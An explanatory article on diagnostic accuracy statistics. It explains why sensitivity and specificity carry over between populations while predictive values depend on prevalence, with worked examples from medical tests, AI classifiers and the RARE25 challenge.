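# Reporting sensitivity and specificity instead of predictive values when a study's prevalence differs from that of deployment

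## Diagnostic accuracy measures and the samples they come from

A diagnostic classifier gives each person a positive or negative result for a condition. It can be a blood test, a scan with a cut-off, or an AI system that reads X-rays or chat messages. To measure its accuracy, researchers run it on a sample of people whose true status they have established some other way, count the errors and turn the counts into percentages. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the percentage of people without it who test negative. The positive and negative predictive values are the percentages of positive and negative results that are correct.

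A patient who tests positive wants to know the positive predictive value, but many researchers report only sensitivity and specificity. They most often omit predictive values when the condition was far more common in their sample than in the deployment population, the people on whom doctors or companies will use the classifier. They do this partly because of arithmetic and partly because of how they obtain their samples.

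### The two-by-two table

Researchers judge a classifier against a reference standard, which Bell, Macaskill and Loy (2020) describe in *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation* as the best available method of finding out whether the disease is present. The disease in their example is a brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The reference standard is an X-ray examination in which doctors pass a catheter into an artery and inject dye. The classifier is a magnetic resonance scan, which is non-invasive but may be less accurate.

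Older papers use the term "gold standard". Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the change to "reference standard" to doubts about whether such standards are always valid. If the reference standard misclassifies a person, that person is counted in the wrong column of the table below, which introduces error into the accuracy measures.

Suppose researchers run a classifier on 200 people, 100 with the condition and 100 without. It returns a positive result for 90 of the people with the condition and misses 10. Of the people without it, 80 correctly test negative and 20 get a false positive.

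| | Condition present | Condition absent | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier positive** | 90 true positives | 20 false positives | 110 |
| **Classifier negative** | 10 false negatives | 80 true negatives | 90 |
| **Column total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Medical statisticians call this a two-by-two table, and machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix. Five quantities come out of it.

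| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of people with the condition whom the classifier calls positive | 90 / 100 = 90% | Left column |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the classifier calls negative | 80 / 100 = 80% | Right column |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | Share of positive results that are correct | 90 / 110 = 82% | Top row |
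| Negative predictive value, NPV | Share of negative results that are correct | 80 / 90 = 89% | Bottom row |
| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of the group that has the condition | 100 / 200 = 50% | Whole table |

The columns hold true status and the rows hold test results. Sensitivity uses only the left column, so it would be 90 out of 100 whether the researchers tested ten people without the condition or ten thousand. Specificity likewise uses only the right column. Predictive values depend on both columns. The PPV is calculated from the top row, which contains 90 people from the left column and 20 from the right, so it would fall if people without the condition made up more of the sample. The researchers set the prevalence at 50% by choosing to recruit 100 people with the condition and 100 without it.

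Sensitivity is easy to mistake for PPV because both have true positives as the numerator. Trevethan compares the mistake to reasoning that because a dog very probably has four legs, an animal with four legs is very probably a dog. One of the published tests he lists, for shoulder pain, has a sensitivity of 96% and a PPV of 15%.

Sensitivity and PPV are sometimes equal, which can make them easier to confuse. The aneurysm study that Bell and colleagues use had 31 patients: 21 true positives, 2 false positives, 2 false negatives and 6 true negatives. Both measures were therefore 21/23. This happens whenever false positives and false negatives are equal in number, and it doesn't mean the two measures are interchangeable.

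Many classifiers produce a score or a measurement, and someone has to choose the threshold for a positive result. Bell and colleagues first count a scan as positive when the bulge is at least 3 mm wide. If they raise the threshold to 4 mm, the test misses four more true cases, so sensitivity falls from 91% to 74%, while specificity rises from 75% (6 of 8) to 87.5% (7 of 8). Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a classifier at a particular threshold. In the running example, the threshold stays fixed.

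Published papers often omit the two-by-two table. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* had to reconstruct it for studies that had not printed one. This takes only simple arithmetic if the sizes of both groups are known. For example, with 100 people who have the condition, 100 who do not, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, there are 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 80 true negatives and 20 false positives. The review found that many studies reported too little information for this calculation.

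### How researchers come by their samples

The simplest way to get a sample is to enrol every eligible patient who arrives at a clinic during some period. Researchers then give all of them both the classifier and the reference standard. Hall, Kea and Wang (2019), in *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1*, treat consecutive enrolment, or a random selection of patients at risk, as the ideal. Prevalence in such a sample estimates how common the condition is among people who reach that clinic by that route, and the sample's predictive values apply to the same people.

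Applying a study's accuracy measures to people outside its sample requires further argument. Of the 31 patients in the aneurysm study, 23 had an aneurysm, a prevalence of 74%. Doctors had chosen these patients for imaging because their symptoms suggested an aneurysm, so the 74% is the prevalence among suspected cases, not in the general public.

A random sample can serve the same purpose for a chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six authors. They drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000 real ones. A language-model classifier screened the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read them blind. The clinicians confirmed such content in six conversations (1.0%). The classifier flagged all six and five others, so its PPV was 6 out of 11, about 55%.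 Ash's operators can use that PPV without adjustment and expect nearly one false alarm for every true one. The estimate is imprecise, though, because it rests on only 11 positive results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 83%.

Researchers who need more cases than a clinic or a chat log will supply can use a case-control design, recruiting people with the condition and people without it separately. Hall and colleagues imagine a study of whether tenderness in the lower right abdomen is a good sign of appendicitis in children. The investigators find their cases in surgical records. For comparison, they pick children of the same age and sex who came to the emergency department with stomach pain and went home without an appendicitis diagnosis. They could pick one such child per case, or five, and that choice sets the study's prevalence, which therefore has no meaning outside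 the study. The prevalence in the running example, with its 100 cases and 100 non-cases, is also set by design.

Some studies report predictive values even though their prevalence differs from that in practice. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* (2026) describes a score for distinguishing two cancers that start in the liver. It used 25 patients with each cancer and listed PPV and NPV among its performance metrics. Those values would hold in a clinic where the two cancers were equally common, but in most of the world one of them, hepatocellular carcinoma, is several times more common than the other.

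An enriched sample is a sample of the intended patients to which researchers have added extra cases of the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) permits this in tests of software that marks suspicious spots on radiology images, because enrichment makes the tests more efficient and less burdensome. The guidance also allows a "stress test", in which researchers add cases that are harder to read than usual, so the sample differs from ordinary practice in difficulty as well as prevalence.

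Researchers also choose the prevalence in an enriched sample. The FDA warns that enrichment biases PPV and NPV, and that correcting them requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study. A team that began with consecutive patients and counted the cases it added can avoid needing an outside estimate by subtracting those cases to recover the original prevalence.

A convenience sample consists of patients or data that were easy to get. In a hospital, these may be the patients who came in while research staff were on duty, except those on whom the test looked difficult to perform. AI researchers often download public image collections, which contain the scans that certain hospitals happened to store, label and release. The prevalence in such a collection results from those decisions, and nobody knows what chance a given patient had of being included.

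Some benchmark papers acknowledge that their samples differ in prevalence from deployment. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI systems that look for damage in drone photographs of power lines, and 37.9% of its items are defects. The paper attributes this figure to how the benchmark was constructed and puts the reported rates on real lines at one to two orders of magnitude lower.

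Messages written for a benchmark are not sampled from a population at all. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that screens users' messages for mental-health crises. They used language models to generate 900 crisis messages and 900 routine messages about matters such as appointments, bills and lab results. The crisis messages are divided into nine categories of 100 each, so neglect is as common as suicide. For a second test, they cut down a public dataset from Nvidia to 397 crisis messages and 397 others. They chose the 50% prevalence in both tests. To estimate how the filter would perform in practice, they assumed much lower rates, such as 2%.

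Even a prevalence that looks realistically low may not match the rate in real use. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) surveyed the queries in a set of health AI benchmarks and found suicidal thoughts in 73 of them, or 0.39%. That figure reflects which datasets were pooled, since 62 of the 73 queries came from a single collection of forum posts. Estimating how often people with suicidal thoughts write to a chatbot would require something like the random sample from Ash.

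### Why consecutive samples are scarce in AI research

Rarity is probably the biggest reason a study's prevalence differs from that of deployment. If 1% of people have a condition, researchers must test about 10,000 people to find 100 cases. Stamatis and colleagues used 600 conversations, which included only six cases, so although their classifier's sensitivity was 100%, the confidence interval reaches down to 54%. The FDA also says that trials in real clinics may be impractical at very low prevalence because they would need so many patients.

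The problem also arises outside medicine. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) covers software that scans the records of AI agents for signs that a test of them was faulty. It suggests that 100 labelled positives would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, and that finding that many may be the hardest part.

The reference standard can also be a burden. For aneurysms, it requires putting a catheter in an artery, and when the condition is rare, nearly everyone in a consecutive sample who undergoes the procedure does not have the condition. For text, it takes clinicians' time. Two clinicians read all 1,800 messages that Nelson and colleagues generated. To find 900 real crisis messages at a prevalence of 1%, they would have had to read about 90,000.

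When a study uses people who have already had the reference standard for some other reason, its prevalence can partly reflect doctors' referral habits. Hall and colleagues give the example of stroke, where the reference standard is an MRI scan. Patients with a drooping face are more likely to get the scan than patients without one. If a drooping face is any sign of stroke, strokes will be more common among the scanned patients than among everyone who came in with suspicious symptoms.

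Existing data are also much quicker to get than new data, and for some subjects they are all that outsiders can get. Nelson and colleagues generated their messages because real ones were too sensitive to obtain. Studies of commercial products usually reuse existing data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Of the 305 with a reported method of data collection, 252 (83%) relied on retrospective data (existing records). Of the 368 with a reported study type, 63 (17%) had a case-control design.

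Retrospective data can be representative, since a hospital can pull every patient from a given year out of its archive. Breast screening programmes examine whole populations and keep the images, and in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, ten of 13 studies used consecutive population cohorts. Only two used enriched or convenience samples. Consecutive recruitment was less common in heart transplantation. *Artificial intelligence optimizes immune rejection prediction and management in heart transplantation*, also from 2026, includes 16 studies of diagnostic accuracy, of which five recruited consecutive patients.

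*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* lists 505 devices with a reported clinical study. The study was retrospective for 193 devices and prospective for 41, but for 259, just over half, the manufacturer's submission did not specify the design. A doctor who reads a predictive value for one of those 259 devices has little way of knowing whether it reflects the prevalence in any real group of patients.

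## Why an unrepresentative sample gives wrong predictive values

The classifier in the running example had a PPV of 82% in a sample where half the people had the condition. Suppose a health service now uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have the condition and 9,900 do not. If its sensitivity is still 90% and its specificity still 80%, the results are as follows.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Row total |
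|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier positive** | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 |
| **Classifier negative** | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 |
| **Column total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 positive results are correct, so the PPV has fallen from 82% to 4.3%. The NPV has risen from 89% to 99.9%, because 7,920 of the 7,930 negative results are correct. As in the study, the classifier misses one in ten people with the condition and gives a false positive to one in five people without it. But there are now 99 people without the condition for each person with it, compared with one in the study, so there are 99 times as many false positives for every true positive.

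### Bayes' theorem

The same numbers follow from Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing a conditional probability. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result given the condition, and PPV is the probability of the condition given a positive result. To get from one to the other, work out what share of the whole population falls into each cell of the table's top row. True positives make up prevalence × sensitivity, and false positives make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). The PPV is the true positives' share divided by the sum of the two, and the bottom row gives the NPV in the same way:

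PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 1%, the PPV is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.198), or 4.3%. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give these formulas to eye researchers. They advise against calculating predictive values directly from a study that oversamples people with the disease, such as a case-control study with one control per case.

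Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, applied the PPV formula to three free detectors of AI-generated images. Western blots are images of protein bands that appear in many biology papers. Gosselin ran the detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 authentic ones from 2015. The most sensitive detector flagged 46 of the fakes and 22 of the authentic blots, so 68% of its positive results in the sample were correct. If 10% of the blots that reach a journal were fake, the PPV would be 19%. If one in 200 were fake, it would be 1%, and an editor who accused every flagged author of fraud would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

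The formula is easier to work with in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true positives' share by the false positives' share gives

PPV odds = prevalence odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In the running example the last term is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. (This is the positive likelihood ratio, which the next section takes up.) At a prevalence of 1% the PPV odds are 1/99 × 4.5, or 1 to 22, meaning 22 false positives for each true one. The corresponding formula for a negative result is

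NPV odds = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

which gives 99 × 8, or 792 correct negative results for each missed case.

### The factor that sampling puts into the PPV

Write the PPV odds formula once for the study sample and once for the deployment population. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, the last term is also the same, and it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

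sample PPV odds / true PPV odds = sample prevalence odds / true prevalence odds

The right-hand side depends only on how the researchers collected their cases and how common the condition really is, not on the classifier. In the running example it is 1 divided by 1/99, or 99, so the sample's PPV odds of 4.5 to 1 are 99 times the true odds of 1 to 22.

Testing any other classifier on the same 200 people would also inflate its PPV odds by a factor of 99, though the error in percentage points would differ. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% would have a PPV of 98% in the sample and 38% at a prevalence of 1%. Its PPV would be 16 points higher than that of the running example's classifier in the sample but 33 points higher in use, so the sample greatly understates the value of high specificity.

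Some researchers calculate this factor on purpose. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) describes ways of picking patient records that are likely to contain a rare outcome, and measures their success by the odds of a case in the enriched sample divided by the odds in a random one. A larger ratio means more cases for the same work. But if someone then calculates a PPV from the enriched sample, the odds corresponding to that PPV will be too high by that same factor.

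The factor can be checked with data from *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008). The data cover 1,295 consecutive patients who saw their family doctors about a painful, swollen or red leg, 289 of whom had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. A blood test for D-dimer, a product of clot breakdown, was positive in 271 of the 289 patients with a clot and 621 of the 1,006 without one, so the PPV was 30%.

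Biesheuvel and colleagues then drew smaller samples from this group. In one version, they kept all 289 patients with a clot and picked 289 of the others at random. About 178 of those others had a positive test, so the PPV calculated directly from this sample would be 271 out of 449, or 60%. The test and the patients with clots were the same, but the PPV doubled from 30% to 60% because the sample included only 28.7% of the patients without a clot. This multiplied the PPV odds by 1/0.287, or 3.48. When they counted each sampled patient without a clot 3.48 times, the PPV returned to 30%.

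They could do this because they knew how many patients without a clot they had started from. In an ordinary case-control study, researchers who take their controls from hospital records usually don't know how many patients came in with the same suspected condition, so they don't know what fraction they sampled. Biesheuvel and colleagues conclude that such a study cannot give a valid PPV.

Samples with equal numbers of cases and non-cases are common in medical imaging. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, prevalence is often about 50% in studies that companies submit for regulatory approval. In a half-and-half sample, the factor is the number of people in deployment without the condition for each person with it: 9 at a prevalence of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

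### Why the study's own data cannot settle the PPV

No analysis of the sample alone can recover the true PPV, however careful it is. Suppose 1% of patients at one hospital have the condition and 40% at another do. Researchers at each hospital recruit 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it, and run the same classifier on them. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80% at both hospitals, the two studies will produce the same two-by-two table, apart from chance variation. Yet the PPV is 4.3% at the first hospital and 75% at the second. Someone who had only the table could not tell which hospital it came from, or therefore which PPV was right.

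With sensitivity and specificity fixed, the PPV at a hospital rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the prevalence there rises from 0 to 1.

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 33% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 47% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 7.5% |

A better classifier than the one in this table, which is for the running example, has the same problem. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, where the PPV falls from 88.9% at a prevalence of 50% to 0.8% at 0.1%. The PPV stays the same only in degenerate cases, such as a specificity of exactly 100%, which means there are no false positives and the PPV is 100% at any prevalence above zero. But observing no false positives among 100 people doesn't show that the specificity is 100%.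 It could easily be 98%, and the PPV at a prevalence of 1% could then be about a third instead of 100%.

Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the kind collected would reveal it. In *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out what case-control data identify in general. They assume that a person's chance of entering the study depends only on whether the person has the outcome. Under that assumption, the data identify the distribution of every other measurement among people with the outcome and among people without it, but not how common the outcome is. In a diagnostic study, the test result is one of those other measurements, so the data identify sensitivity and specificity but not predictive values, which also depend on how common the outcome is.

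Collecting more data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. A formula from Ying and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval for the sample's PPV of 75% to 87% with 100 people in each group, and 81.2% to 82.4% with 10,000 in each. The true PPV at a prevalence of 1% is 4.3%, so the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. A narrow confidence interval is arguably worse than a wide one here, because readers tend to take it as a sign of quality.

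The economist Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that medical researchers understand imprecision from small samples well but pay too little attention to problems of identification, which are often more severe. He sees two ways to obtain predictive values. Researchers can test a representative sample of the relevant population, or they can estimate sensitivity and specificity elsewhere, assume that both apply to that population, and combine them with a known prevalence. In a case-control study, the prevalence for the second method has to come from outside the data, typically from the literature, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes.

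Doctors know more about prevalence than this argument assumes. A doctor may not know the prevalence of a rare cancer among a clinic's patients, but does know that it isn't 90%. Such knowledge narrows the range of possible PPVs. If the prevalence is between 1% and 5%, the PPV in the running example is between 4.3% and 19%. Manski has worked out limits of this kind for COVID-19 tests, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) extends them to cases where the reference standard is sometimes wrong. But all the narrowing comes from what the doctor already knew about prevalence, and the study's 50% prevalence contributes nothing to it.

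Researchers can rarely observe how one classifier's PPV changes between groups, because they need to know the true status of every case in each group. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) provides an example from finance. Its classifier scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of a scheduled economic announcement. Official calendars show which detections were real. Huang, Wan and Ou ran the classifier on three sets of dates.

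| Dates scanned | Number of dates | Share with a real announcement | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US central bank's meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

An analyst who averaged the PPVs from the first two sets would expect 95.5% on the third. The measured PPV was 18.3%, and the prediction from Bayes' theorem was 17.7%. The prediction was this close partly because Huang and colleagues used the third set's own sensitivity, about 66%, which an analyst would not normally know in advance. With the 90% sensitivity from the meeting calendar, the prediction would have been about 23%, still far closer to the measured PPV than 95.5%.

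The PPV on the meeting calendar was 100% because every date had an announcement, which made false positives impossible. A classifier that flagged dates at random would also have had a PPV of 100%. When prevalence is low, false positives sharply lower the PPV, but a sample made up almost entirely of true cases contains almost no information about the false positive rate.

### The trap in a high NPV

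Enrichment makes the PPV too high and the NPV too low. At a prevalence of 1%, the NPV in the running example rises from 89% to 99.9%. This does little to make up for the poor PPV, because most of the 99.9% comes from the low prevalence rather than the classifier. A rule that returned a negative result for everyone would have an NPV of one minus the prevalence, which here is 99%.

Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, has the same weakness. Baygin and colleagues compared an always-negative rule with a screening model that had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, in 10,000 cases of which 100 were positive. The rule's accuracy was 99.0% and the model's was 94.9%, even though the rule found none of the positives. The rule's PPV was undefined because it gave no positive results.

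When few patients have a disease, even a test no better than a coin toss has a high NPV. Eisenberg (1995), in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, gives the case of a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, whose results are unrelated to the disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, the test's NPV is 90%. A good test, with 90% for both, has an NPV of 98.8% among the same patients. The share of negative results that are missed cases is 10% for the first test and 1.2% for the second, an approximately eightfold difference that is easy to overlook when comparing the NPVs.

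When prevalence is low, even a test with poor sensitivity can have an acceptable NPV. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* raises this objection to a rule many doctors learn, that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a disease out. One of the image detectors in Gosselin's study missed 39 of the 48 fake blots and wrongly flagged 6 of the 48 authentic ones. If one blot in 200 were fake, the detector's NPV would be 99.54%, but an editor who assumed that every blot was authentic would be right 99.50% of the time.

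*Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology* recommends comparing the NPV with one minus the prevalence in its guidance on validating laboratory tests. In the running example, a negative result reduces the probability of the condition substantially, from 1% to 0.13%, but a negative result from the image detector reduces it only from 0.50% to 0.46%.

The guidance also cites a study of a blood marker for sepsis as an example of an excellent NPV. The researchers tested 100 patients with suspected sepsis, at a prevalence of 4%, and the marker had an NPV of 100% and a specificity of 28%. Declaring all 100 patients free of sepsis would have given an NPV of 96%. The marker's NPV is based on only about 27 negative results, so its 95% confidence interval extends down to roughly 87%, and one cannot tell from these data whether the marker does better than declaring every patient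 free of sepsis.

### RARE25: one set of images at two prevalences

A recent medical AI competition lets us check the arithmetic directly. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a challenge to find early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, long-term acid reflux alters the lining of the lower gullet and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular camera examinations so that doctors can look for neoplasia, abnormal growth that can be removed if caught early. Neoplasia is rare, and the paper puts the annual risk that the altered lining progresses to cancer at well below 1%.

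The organisers released 3,095 images for training, 158 of which showed neoplasia, and kept back a test set from 12 medical centres. The test set had 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12%. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final system. The organisers ranked the teams by PPV at 90% sensitivity, which is the share of a system's alarms that are correct when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the neoplasia images.

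They calculated this PPV in two ways. The first used the full test set. For the second, they kept all 23,176 normal images and randomly drew about 232 neoplasia images, one for every 100 normal ones. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and took the median PPV.

The best system, which combined 40 models and came from the German Cancer Research Center, had a PPV of 0.320 on the full set and a median of 0.035 on the resampled sets, where no team reached 0.04. Yet the system is still useful for telling the two kinds of image apart. For a neoplasia image and a normal image picked at random from the full set, there is a 92% chance that it gives the neoplasia image the higher score.

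Bayes' theorem accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV. At a sensitivity of 90%, the system catches about 2,909 of the 3,232 neoplasia images. These make up 32% of its alarms, so there must be about 6,180 false alarms, which is 27% of the normal images. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, the theorem gives a PPV of about 0.033, compared with the published 0.035. The small gap may arise because the score cutoff that catches 90% of 232 images varies from draw to draw.

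This agreement confirms the calculation, but it does not show whether the system would perform as well in a clinic. Resampling changes only the ratio of the two kinds of image. The neoplasia images in each draw come from the same 3,232, with the same mix of obvious and subtle lesions, so sensitivity and specificity could not change. The ratio of 1 to 100 is also the organisers' estimate of the ratio in surveillance. If the true ratio were 1 to 1,000, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 0.003.

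Jaspers and colleagues describe the full test set, in which 12% of images are positive, as sampled to reflect the low prevalence that doctors meet in routine surveillance, yet their own resampling assumes a prevalence of about 1%. A reader of that description could reasonably take 0.320 to be the PPV in practice and expect about two false alarms for every correct one. At one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, there would be about 28 false alarms for every correct one.

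## Which measures do not depend on prevalence, and under what condition

Every calculation so far of a PPV at a new prevalence has kept the study's sensitivity and specificity. The argument for doing so usually runs like this:

1. Researchers calculate sensitivity only from people with the condition, and specificity only from people without it.
2. Changing the ratio of the two groups therefore changes neither measure, as long as the people in each group are still the same sort of people.
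3. In the deployment population, people with the condition test positive as often as those in the sample did, and so do people without it.
4. So sensitivity and specificity carry over from the sample to the deployment population, whatever the prevalence there.

The first two steps are arithmetic and always true. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third step, an empirical claim that comes close to restating it. The arithmetic shows only that a difference in prevalence is not in itself a reason to expect different error rates, and there may be other reasons to expect them.

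Machine-learning researchers call the case in which the argument succeeds "prevalence shift" or "label shift". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it using a label y (here, whether a person has the condition) and inputs x (the scan, blood value or text given to the classifier). P(y) may differ between sample and deployment, but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. The classifier's results within each class then also have the same distribution, so step 3 follows. Step 3 requires slightly less than this, because two hospitals' scans could differ in ways that don't affect the classifier's results.

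Researchers can easily violate this requirement by accident. Suppose the researchers in the running example add 100 healthy volunteers to their 100 people without the condition, and all the volunteers test negative. Specificity rises from 80% to 90% (180 out of 200) because the volunteers are easier to classify than the people already in the sample, not because prevalence has fallen from 50% to 33%.

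In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) added negatives in two ways when evaluating a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The area under the ROC curve (a summary of sensitivity and specificity over all thresholds, defined below) did not change when they added negatives at random, but it rose when they added only negatives with very low scores. The next section covers how often real populations differ in this way.

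### Covariate shift, and whether the inputs are causes or effects

Under covariate shift, the quantity that stays fixed between two populations is the chance of disease given the inputs, P(y | x), while the mix of inputs differs. For example, suppose a risk score based on age and smoking is positive only for older smokers. Two towns of 10,000 people each have the same disease risk within each age and smoking group, but different numbers of people in those groups.

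| Group | Risk of disease | People in town A | People in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger non-smokers | 1% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Younger smokers | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Older non-smokers | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Older smokers (positive) | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Town A has 450 people with the disease, of whom 200 are older smokers. Town B has 1,020, of whom 800 are older smokers.

| | Town A | Town B |
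|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 78% |
| Specificity | 92% | 64% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

Sensitivity and specificity differ greatly between the two towns, but the PPV is the same, only because everyone who tests positive has the same 20% risk. If the score also flagged the two 5% groups, the PPV would be 8% in town A and 12.5% in town B. With the score as it is, town A's PPV is correct for town B, but the standard correction, which applies Bayes' theorem to town A's sensitivity and specificity with town B's prevalence, would give a PPV of 38%, nearly twice the true figure.

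Which kind of shift to expect depends largely on whether the measured features cause the disease or result from it. Age and smoking are causes of disease, so a town with more older smokers has more disease, and older smokers make up a larger share of its patients. A cough or a shadow on an X-ray is an effect of disease. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives flu season as an example of a prevalence shift, because pneumonia surges and a patient with its symptoms becomes more likely to have it, while the way pneumonia produces symptoms stays fairly stable.

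*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) roughly distinguishes risk prediction, which often uses causes of the outcome, from diagnosis, which often uses effects of the disease. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, assume the diagnostic structure for the same reason, and think it holds in many clinical settings. But *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that even predictions from a symptom, which remain reliable when prevalence changes, can fail if the way the disease produces that symptom changes.

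Many classifiers use both causes and effects of what they predict. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) sorts the inputs to a diagnosis into risk factors, symptoms, and alternative explanations for the symptoms, such as another illness or a drug. When a classifier uses all three, there is no general reason to expect either P(x | y) or P(y | x) to stay fixed.

Adding a risk factor to an image classifier can make its sensitivity and specificity depend on the patient population. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) looks at diseases that become more common with age and that show up on an X-ray or a heart tracing. When the age mix of the patients changes, the probability of disease given the image alone changes too, but the probability given both image and age does not, so the paper recommends using age as an input. In its simulations,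 this matters a good deal in one scenario and hardly at all in another. The advice is sound for anyone who wants stable probabilities. But in an older population, a classifier that uses age will flag a larger share of people both with and without the disease, much as the smoking score did. A classifier that used only the image would keep its sensitivity and specificity, provided that age affects the image only through the disease.

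Causal direction doesn't matter if the sample differs from the deployment population only because researchers sampled by disease status. Sampling this way leaves P(x | y) unchanged whatever the inputs are, so a case-control study of the smoking score in town A would still find a sensitivity of about 44% and a specificity of about 92%. Causal direction becomes important when the researchers want to apply those results to town B.

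### Which common measures change

Under a pure prevalence shift with a fixed threshold, any measure that depends only on sensitivity and specificity stays the same. Measures that also depend on the relative sizes of the two groups change, except in special cases. The table gives both kinds for the running example. Calculating the two areas under curves requires scores, so for these the table assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each class, and that the threshold gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

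| Measure | What it is | At 50% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive likelihood ratio | Sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | Positive likelihood ratio / negative likelihood ratio | 36 | 36 |
| Youden's index | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
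| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are correct | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between result and true status, each coded 0 or 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy) | 0.70 | 0.07 |
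| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average PPV over all levels of sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The likelihood ratios are the most useful of the stable measures because they convert directly into predictive values through the odds formulas given earlier. In the running example, a positive result multiplies the odds of the condition by 4.5 and a negative result divides them by 8. The German paper *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* recommends likelihood ratios to doctors for this purpose. Its example is a heart-rhythm test with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%, giving a positive likelihood ratio of about 3.9. At a prevalence of 8.4%, a positive result raises the probability of atrial fibrillation to 26%.

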